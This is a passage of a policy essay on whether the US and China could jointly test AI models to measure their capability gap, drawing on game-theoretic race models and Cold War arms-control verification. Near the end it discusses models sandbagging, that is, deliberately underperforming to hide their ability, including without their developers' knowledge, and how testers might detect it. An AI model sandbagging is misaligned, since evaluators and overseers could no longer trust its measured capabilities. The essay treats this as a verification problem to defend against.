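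Stafford and Trager also examined deals in which the leader can't see the laggard's research, or the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, and found that some still hold. These versions include doubt about cheating but assume the starting gap is known. The draft compares the bargain with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is mixed, since some of the studies the draft cites found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons.

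Camacho and colleagues give the leader a different reason not to share when the gap is large. A very backward rival can't build many weapons, and the leader wants to keep it that way. In their model, if conflict is certain and the rival fully absorbs what is shared, a leader with capacity 100 ends up with 50 after sharing. Refusing is better for the leader only if the rival's capacity is below 12.5. Without sharing, the leader does worst against a rival with a third of its capacity, ending up with about 33, so it gains most by helping that rival.

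These models assume that both sides know the gap, but their formulas also suggest what happens when the leader doesn't. Suppose the rival's capacity is equally likely to be 5 or 25, and the leader will learn which before arming.

| Rival's capacity | Leader's payoff if it refuses | Leader's payoff if it shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 50 |
| 25 | 38 | 50 |
| Equally likely to be 5 or 25 | 51 | 50 |
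| Known to be 15 | 47 | 50 |

A leader that knew the rival's capacity was 15 would share. The uncertain leader, whose estimate also averages 15, refuses because it gains more by refusing when the capacity is 5 than it loses by refusing when the capacity is 25. If it could measure the capacity before deciding, it would refuse at 5, share at 25 and average about 57. Uncertainty therefore prevents some sharing that would have helped the leader, even though its estimate is unbiased.

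This example depends on the two sides fighting over their combined output, but nuclear powers don't expect to divide each other's economies after a war. The model also includes the chance of peace, and leaders share more readily as peace becomes more likely. That result is easier to apply to Washington and Beijing.

### Which assumptions fail for states

In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters. But a country that is behind in AI also releases models, and its mistakes can hurt everyone, so they worked out what happens when both states' safety counts. If it counts equally, η is 0.9, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and neither state knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.44 instead of 0.8 when the better performer always wins. Each state's caution hurts only its own chances in the race, while part of the benefit goes to its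 rival.

The model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that assumption in a model where two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, even a certain win isn't worth that risk. States near parity are the most tempted to race, and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. Officials who see losing to China as the worst possible outcome would rate the harm from a catastrophe much lower.

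States also don't choose a safety level the way a player in these games does. American companies decide how much testing to do before a release, and the government influences them only indirectly. A government that learns its rival is close might want more caution, while its companies might respond to the same news by releasing sooner.

None of the models covers the decision governments face, which is whether to share when the gap is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model includes uncertainty about capabilities but no sharing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, progress is hidden but the firms start level. In the two models of sharing, both sides know the starting gap. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' work, players either know a capability exactly or know only the range it came from, whereas a joint assessment would give both governments a better but still uncertain estimate. The models also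 don't cover a government whose estimate is consistently too high.

The public condition in these models also assumes disclosure, which states would have to agree to. With η = 0.9, capabilities between 0 and 3, and the better performer always winning, a state at the top of the range has an expected payoff of 1 if both sides keep their capabilities secret, because it can win while being fully safe. If both sides must reveal them, its expected payoff falls to 0.85, because it would have to cut corners on safety if its rival turned out to be close. A weak state with a capability of 0.5 gains slightly from disclosure, from 0.110 to 0.115. A leader confident of its position would therefore probably want something in return for joining a shared assessment, while its rival would have a small reason to join without compensation.

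## Joint measurement between rivals in arms control

If two rivals each suspect that a deal would help the other more, they could try to settle the question by measuring together. In the mid-1990s, political scientists debated whether such information eases this fear. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on the size of their armies but had much more success measuring nuclear tests together.

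### Whether information calms the fear

The realist John Mearsheimer began the argument with *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He wrote that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior" and that states weighing cooperation must think mainly about relative gains. In his view, NATO helped keep the peace in Cold War Europe only because it reflected the balance of power between the superpowers.

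Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, answered that institutions can help states by supplying information. Realists say that a state in an uncertain world must assume the worst about others. A state that does so passes up policies that would serve it better on average in order to avoid a disaster that may be unlikely. Better information reduces the need for this, so realists, who have always valued intelligence, should also value an institution that supplies it. Keohane and Martin extended the argument to relative gains. If states turn down deals because they suspect that their partners will gain more, information about how the gains are divided is especially useful to them. An institution could provide it, for example by disclosing its members' military spending and forces.

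That example comes from alliances, whose members have less to hide from each other than rivals do. Keohane and Martin accepted that institutions would not matter between two states with perfectly conflicting interests, and left later research to determine when institutions can supply reliable information. Mearsheimer's view of NATO suggests a pessimistic answer, since a measuring body would see only what powerful states let it see. Both sides agreed that the question needed more evidence.

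The argument that information reassures rivals is strongest when their suspicions are exaggerated, because an accurate measurement can also confirm a fear. Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, observed that few people who discuss nuclear disarmament ask whether transparency is desirable.

During the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, Britain had to consider what inspections would reveal about its own weakness. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes an Admiralty warning that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack. If inspectors had revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have had reason to fear that the promise was worthless.

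### Counting troops in Vienna

In 1973 twelve NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact countries began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted each side to reduce to about 700,000 ground troops. The negotiators had to agree on how many troops each side had before they could work out how many it would have to remove.

In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact reported about 805,000 ground troops in the area, while NATO estimated that the Pact had about 960,000. NATO had roughly 790,000 of its own there. To bring both sides down to 700,000, the West would have had to remove 90,000 troops, and the East would have had to remove 105,000 by the Pact's figure or 260,000 by NATO's. If the two sides had signed a treaty based on the Pact's figure and NATO's estimate was right, the East would have kept 855,000 troops, 155,000 more than the West.

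The dispute over data was about relative gains, and neither side could check the other's figure on the ground. Part of the difference between their figures may have come from definitions, because some uniformed men in the East did construction and other work that civilians did in the West.

NATO's own count was also open to dispute. The CIA's declassified papers include instructions for the American delegation at a NATO conference to enter a formal reservation if the allies voted for Pact totals materially higher than those agreed in June. The Americans here were resisting a larger estimate of the threat, which counts against the idea that NATO simply inflated its figures.

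Using newly available archives on Warsaw Pact policy, Christoph Bluth found that the Eastern side tried to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. Soviet military leaders also believed in the 1980s that the conventional balance was shifting towards the West. An agreed count of soldiers might therefore have done little to reassure them, since they were presumably more worried about Western weapons.

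For years the United States insisted on agreement about the number of Eastern troops before any treaty. Another CIA document records that the National Security Council reconsidered this after the Soviet Union hinted that it might accept effective verification. The president then authorized a private proposal to Moscow to postpone the count in exchange for reductions the West could verify. In December 1985 NATO formally offered to start with a small withdrawal without an agreed count, subject to thirty inspections a year, but the East would not accept inspections on that scale. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

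The dispute over the troop count delayed the talks for about a decade, but it was only part of the reason they failed. After NATO set it aside, inspections became the obstacle. The two sides also disagreed about the aim of the talks. According to *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, the Soviet delegation objected even to the word "balanced" in the title of the talks because it implied larger cuts in the East.

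In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published new figures and claimed "rough parity" with NATO. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. But a senior European diplomat quoted in the same newspaper's *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* expected the figures to make little difference to the new talks due to open that March, because NATO now cared more about limiting each category of troops and weapons and verifying those limits.

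Those talks produced a treaty in November 1990 that capped tanks, artillery and aircraft. A cap makes the starting number much less important, because inspectors can check what is left. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* had criticized the Vienna talks for counting men instead of tanks or aircraft, and the later treaty supports that criticism. Counting equipment didn't end the arguments. The figures the Soviet Union presented at the signing differed so much from its earlier ones that American officials suspected it of understating its holdings.

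### Why Soviet bombs looked too big

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for years, but both said they were complying. The Americans checked from a distance, by recording the seismic waves from each Soviet test and converting their strength into an explosive yield:

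magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

American scientists had worked out the constants A and B from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Analysts who don't correct for this difference will overestimate the yield. The Americans had known about the problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

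In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests far above the limit. The next year its scientific reviewers agreed that the yield estimates needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. If yields in Kazakhstan had been overestimated by the same factor of 3.75 as in Alaska, half a correction on the logarithmic scale would have left a factor of about 1.9, and a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like 290. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the bias introduced by the reviewers' caution led the US government to repeatedly accuse the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the charges on a failure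 to allow for geology.

Officials also misdescribed the random error. The government rated its method as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore actually be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or lower, and a Soviet planner could not count on the error making a test look smaller. Analysts could have reduced the error to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5, by combining independent measurements of three kinds of wave, each accurate to within a factor of two.

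The treaty already had a remedy for the bias. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests at each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the United States delayed it partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

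### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to measure nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded one of their own bombs while the other's scientists measured it, in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September. For CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

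The method has its own errors. If the scientists are wrong by one metre about the distance between bomb and cable, their estimate of a yield near 150 kilotons will be off by about 50 kilotons. The Reagan administration claimed the method was accurate to within 30 per cent for large explosions in familiar rock.

In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had registered an American "violation". The American ambassador at the testing talks said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. Both measurements fit a true yield of 140, since a 30 per cent error allows readings from about 108 to 182.

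The two governments then agreed on new verification rules that included both methods. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations. The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in September, and ratification followed on 11 December, sixteen years after the signing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes this to the success of the experiments.

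van der Vink and Paine are less impressed. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic stations would measure about as accurately as CORRTEX. They think ratification took so long mainly because the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing, and the dispute over measurement gave those administrations a reason to wait. One of them worked for a seismology consortium and the other for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan, so they weren't neutral about methods. But the Nevada readings support them on the technical point. If they are also right about the politics, the experiment helped because it removed an excuse, and it might have done much less for a government that had no wish to sign.

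### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals seldom allow this kind of access. In their model, one state wants to check that another isn't arming. For a deal to hold, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using what it learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

Suppose a state gains by cheating unless inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. If inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance of catching cheating would also show the other side where to strike, no level of inspection works. If that danger begins at 80 per cent, any level between 60 and 80 per cent works. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

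A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of guilt. In the Coe and Vaynman model, a state without a deal shuts monitors out even when everybody knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and it had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging Saddam's overthrow.

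Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without revealing much else. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States asked for inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed giving inspectors access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The Soviet Union also decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it, and the two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could reveal even less by reporting only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it. An article in War on the Rocks extends their argument to agreements on AI, and warns that a race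 that might end in a lasting monopoly gives rivals less reason for restraint than nuclear parity did.

### Why a bomb was easier to measure than an army

A kiloton meant the same thing in Moscow and Washington, and the treaty set the limit at 150 kilotons. The two sides had also agreed on the instruments before the explosion in Nevada, so when the readings differed by 15 to 23 kilotons, they could treat the difference as ordinary error. In Vienna, the size of an army depended on who counted as a soldier, and a difference of 155,000 men looked like a lie because each side presented a total that the other couldn't check.

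The yield of one explosion also reveals little about how the bomb works or where others are kept. The two governments shared the yields with each other, but the United States refused to publish them, even though the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to publication. A complete, verifiable count of an army would have disclosed much more, including where its units were and how many were under strength.

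Politics accounts for some of the difference. The experiment took place under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted agreements, and the same Soviet government signed the treaties on missiles and conventional forces. But measurement seems to matter separately. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964 and similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved in between, which let each side count the other's missile silos without asking permission. Relations also improved in those years, which may explain part of the change.

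The negotiators in Vienna also had a harder question to answer. The cables in Nevada had to show only whether one explosion exceeded a limit, and that result did not show which country was ahead in nuclear weapons. A troop count would have shown which side was ahead and by how much, so each side had a great deal to lose from a wrong count.

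## Joint testing of AI models

AI has no equivalent yet of the 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests. The closest thing is a test that Britain and the United States ran in July 2026, but the two are allies and were assessing a Chinese model.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. One of their two tests, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The early stages include reproducing a crash. The last and most severe is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

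The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model reached the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | Not given | 20 |
| Step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

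ExploitBench also gives credit for the earlier stages, and its overall score was 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time, so K3 may be rather better than this result suggests. Luck is much less likely to explain K3's failure to reach the last stage on any of 41 flaws. The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access. However, their test network had no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms.

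NIST explains that the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models use more tasks in more areas of hacking. The margin of error for K3 is therefore wider, and the estimate will be too low if the model is unusually bad at attacking browsers.

The testers switched off the outer safeguards that public versions of the American models have. This was the right way to compare what the models can do, because otherwise a refusal by an American model would have counted as a failure. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An ordinary criminal using a public American model would run into filters that K3 doesn't have, so the practical gap between K3 and the American models is smaller than the scores suggest.

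The test gave Washington and London useful evidence, but Beijing had little reason to accept it because two Western governments had chosen the subject and the tests. The tests did not estimate the lag in months, and they covered only hacking, where the American lead seems to be unusually large.

### Tests among allies

The American and British institutes had already worked together on a test of OpenAI's o1, which they ran before the model's release and published in December 2024. In November 2024, governments had launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members ran a pilot test using Britain's Inspect software and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

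The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and highlighted how much small differences in method can affect a score. Even a modest difference matters when someone converts scores into months. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of the tasks in one institute's set-up and 40 per cent in another's. The odds of success differ by a factor of 1.5, which is about 70 points on CAISI's scale. At 54 points a month, the two institutes' estimates for the same model would differ by 1.3 months. Allies can resolve this by comparing their settings, but rivals might suspect each other of cheating.

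The network's first members did not include China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret this in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. A research academy under China's industry ministry has published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first batch. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The commitments and the backdoor report concern safety and security, and they don't measure how capable the best models are.

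Both governments took part in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries. It is a review of existing research, so it gave them a common summary of the evidence without either having to test anything.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls. The second Trump administration let the dialogue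 lapse.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart it in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Trump was less enthusiastic and told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing.

Before the next round, the American side was thinking about cyberattacks rather than measurement. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported an American idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-enabled attacks. Washington also wanted to raise distillation and worried that China might develop a model as good at hacking as Mythos. The source for this account did not mention joint testing.

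Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and announced that the dialogue existed. Bessent also said that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thought such a system could work without trust because both sides need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities. But earlier hotlines have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

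The leaders confirmed both arrangements a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council statements side by side, and their wording is almost the same. The two sides would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents. But they used different names for the dialogue, because Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence".

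Bessent's 10 November plan to exchange best practices for testing came closest to joint testing. The governments would share methods, but neither would have to share scores or let the other test its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

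After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. An agreement on pre-release requirements would need a common way of testing models.

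### What a joint test would give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways that working with a rival on AI safety could backfire. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or let the rival plant something harmful in a shared tool. The paper argues that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and shared protocols than on testing or shared infrastructure.

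Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset. A test is more open-ended and can uncover abilities that nobody had mentioned, so each side has less control over what the other learns. Protocols are written procedures, and rivals can often base them on what both already know.

Joint testing is difficult partly because testers need good techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their scores on many tasks, and developers of some reasoning models have since added this instruction to the models' system prompts. A rival can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to track its own progress towards that ability. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge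 may themselves involve secrets.

These risks vary with the test. ExploitBench is public, so using it with China would not reveal secret questions, but developers can train on public tests. Held-out tasks avoid that problem only until the rival has seen them. Governments could afford to write new tasks for every round. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early work on secure testing environments that keep the test data private. Tests that ask a model to attack real software should use flaws that its makers have already fixed, because both governments would end up with the attack.

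*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued safety talks because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would probably become more cautious about joint testing.

### Whose models, and who tests them

The United States and China could begin with an open-weight model that anyone can download. Each would test it with its own methods, and they would then compare scores. The comparison would show how much the two countries' testers disagree about the same model, and therefore how much of the dispute over the lead comes from differences in testing methods, though it would not measure the lead itself.

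Measuring the lead requires access to the best models from both countries, which is becoming harder for foreigners to get. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the order for Fable 5, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to the most capable Chinese models, according to Quartz (2026).

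Each side could keep its models at home and still let the other test them. One possible procedure is as follows:

1. Both governments agree on the subjects, the number of attempts and the token budget.
2. Each writes half of the tasks and keeps them sealed.
3. Each developer registers a fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from the weights that would change if the weights did.
4. The developer runs the other side's tasks on its own computers while visiting testers watch.
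5. Both sides score the recorded answers.

The visitors would never hold the weights, but the developer would see the tasks, so nobody could reuse them. The fingerprint would show whether the developer had changed the model after registering it, but not whether that model was the developer's best. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on "verifiable audits", which let others confirm that a reported result is accurate. The tools for these audits need protection too, since a rival could hide a flaw in one and later use it to fake results. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

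CAISI would be the obvious tester for the United States, but China's choice is less clear. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says that both governments need to build more capacity, because companies and universities have much of the expertise, while government has the authority to make policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that, without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". An outside tester might help. METR has experience with internal models, but only American ones, and Beijing might prefer a tester from a country such as Singapore.

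Each side would be tempted to write tasks on which its own models do well. If the American half of the test showed a lag of eight months and the Chinese half showed three, averaging them to 5.5 would hide the disagreement. It would be better to report the two halves separately, along with the results for each subject.

#### Models that nobody has released

A joint test of released models would not measure the gap between internal models. Neither government is likely to show the other its companies' newest internal models, but both might be more willing to submit older ones. Each side could submit the best model it had six months earlier, whether or not its developer had released it.

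A joint test of older models would put an upper limit on the current lag. Suppose it showed that the Chinese model was four months behind the American one six months ago. If the lag is measured as the time since the United States reached China's current level, it can grow by at most one month per month, so China could be no more than ten months behind now. The test would set no lower limit, because China might have caught up since. It could therefore reassure Beijing that the United States had not pulled far ahead in secret, but it would do less to reassure an official in Washington who feared that China was almost level.

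### How a side might cheat

Whether a side would cheat by overstating or understating its capabilities depends on how the governments plan to use the result. A follower that wants the leader to share a model has a reason to look stronger than it is, because the leader loses nothing by sharing a six-month-old model if the follower already has a better one. A country that has agreed to limit dangerous capabilities has a reason to make its models look weak.

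Testers have several defences against inflated scores. New tasks remove the advantage of training on old ones, an agreed token budget stops one side from giving its model far more computing power, and a model fingerprint reveals a late change of model.

Hidden ability is harder to detect. If the developer has released the model, testers can compare the submitted version with the public one, but small differences are easy to miss. If the public version solves 50 per cent of the tasks and the submitted version deliberately solves only 35 per cent, the model looks about two months older than it is on CAISI's scale. That 15-point difference is only about twice its standard error with 100 tasks for each version, but more than four times with 400, which would be hard to explain as chance. Testers have no public version to compare with an internal model, so they would need its training records or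 the freedom to retrain it. Developers are unlikely to offer either to a rival.

Both countries would also benefit from better ways to detect models that sandbag without their developers' knowledge. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named testing such models as a possible subject for technical exchanges, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

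### Scores, months or a single answer

The governments would also have to decide how much of the result to report to each other, and whether to publish it.

| What they report | What the leader learns about sharing | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, by subject | The rival's lag in each ability | Where each side is weak |
| One lag in months | Roughly what a brand-new model would give away | How close the race is |
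| Whether the rival's best model beats the one on offer | Whether sharing that model would narrow the lead | Only whether the lag is longer or shorter than the age of that model |

The last option reveals the least, and in some cases it is enough. In the earlier example, the leader considers sharing a six-month-old model with a rival that is equally likely to be three or nine months behind, so it expects to lose 1.5 months of its lead on average. If that model and the rival's take the same new tasks, and the testers report only which did better, the leader learns whether sharing would shorten its lead by three months or not at all.

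Test error matters little here. CAISI's margin of error for one model was 28 points, so the margin for the difference between two models would be about 40 points, or roughly three weeks of progress. The testers might therefore misjudge which model is better if the rival's model were within about three weeks of the one on offer, but in that case the transfer would narrow the lead by less than a month.

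A single answer would also keep two close rivals from learning exactly how close they are, knowledge that could encourage them to cut corners on safety. A single answer is less useful for a new model, because the leader already knows that its newest model is better than the rival's and needs to know by how many months. The governments could compromise by reporting a range, such as three to six months.

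Publishing the results would let independent researchers check them, but it would make both governments more careful about what they allowed the testers to see. A confidential exchange is probably a more realistic start.

### How far the dialogue should go

MacCarthy and Schonander want a much more modest dialogue. They think technical experts should regularly exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing risk, and that neither side should make its actions conditional on concessions from the other. They would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

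The proposal would let the two sides compare methods on an open-weight model, since neither would have to give anything up. It leaves little room for measuring the lead. A country would be unlikely to submit its best models unless the other did the same, and the proposal is meant to avoid that kind of bargain. Such a bargain would probably be too much for a first meeting, but exchanging methods alone would do little to show either government what it would lose through a transfer.

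Others would go further than joint testing. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks the two governments could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and other dangers. He expected much less from the first meeting, perhaps an agreement on what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Such an agreement would help with joint testing, because the two sides would need to agree on which models to include.

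Xiao makes the clearest Chinese case for technical work. She proposes a joint working group that would meet regularly, and thinks the two countries could come closer to agreeing on how to evaluate models and what testing to expect before release. She criticizes Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda. Her suggestion that governments avoid new sanctions just before a meeting is sensible, though Washington would find it hard to follow while accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models.

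Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April about China's lag, suggested at the Brookings event that the two sides start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage, partly because the two sides lack the data it would need. That is a fair objection to negotiating limits now, but it also supports starting joint testing, which would produce some of the missing data.

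Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, doubted that the alert system would reduce competition much. He told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage, and that the arrangement left out the private sector. A joint test would have to include companies because they own the models. The American developers would have to agree to take part or be legally required to.

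Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that American officials increasingly fear China's ability to spread AI through its industry at low cost more than any single Chinese model. A joint test of the best models would not measure that ability, so Washington could accept the result and still refuse to share.
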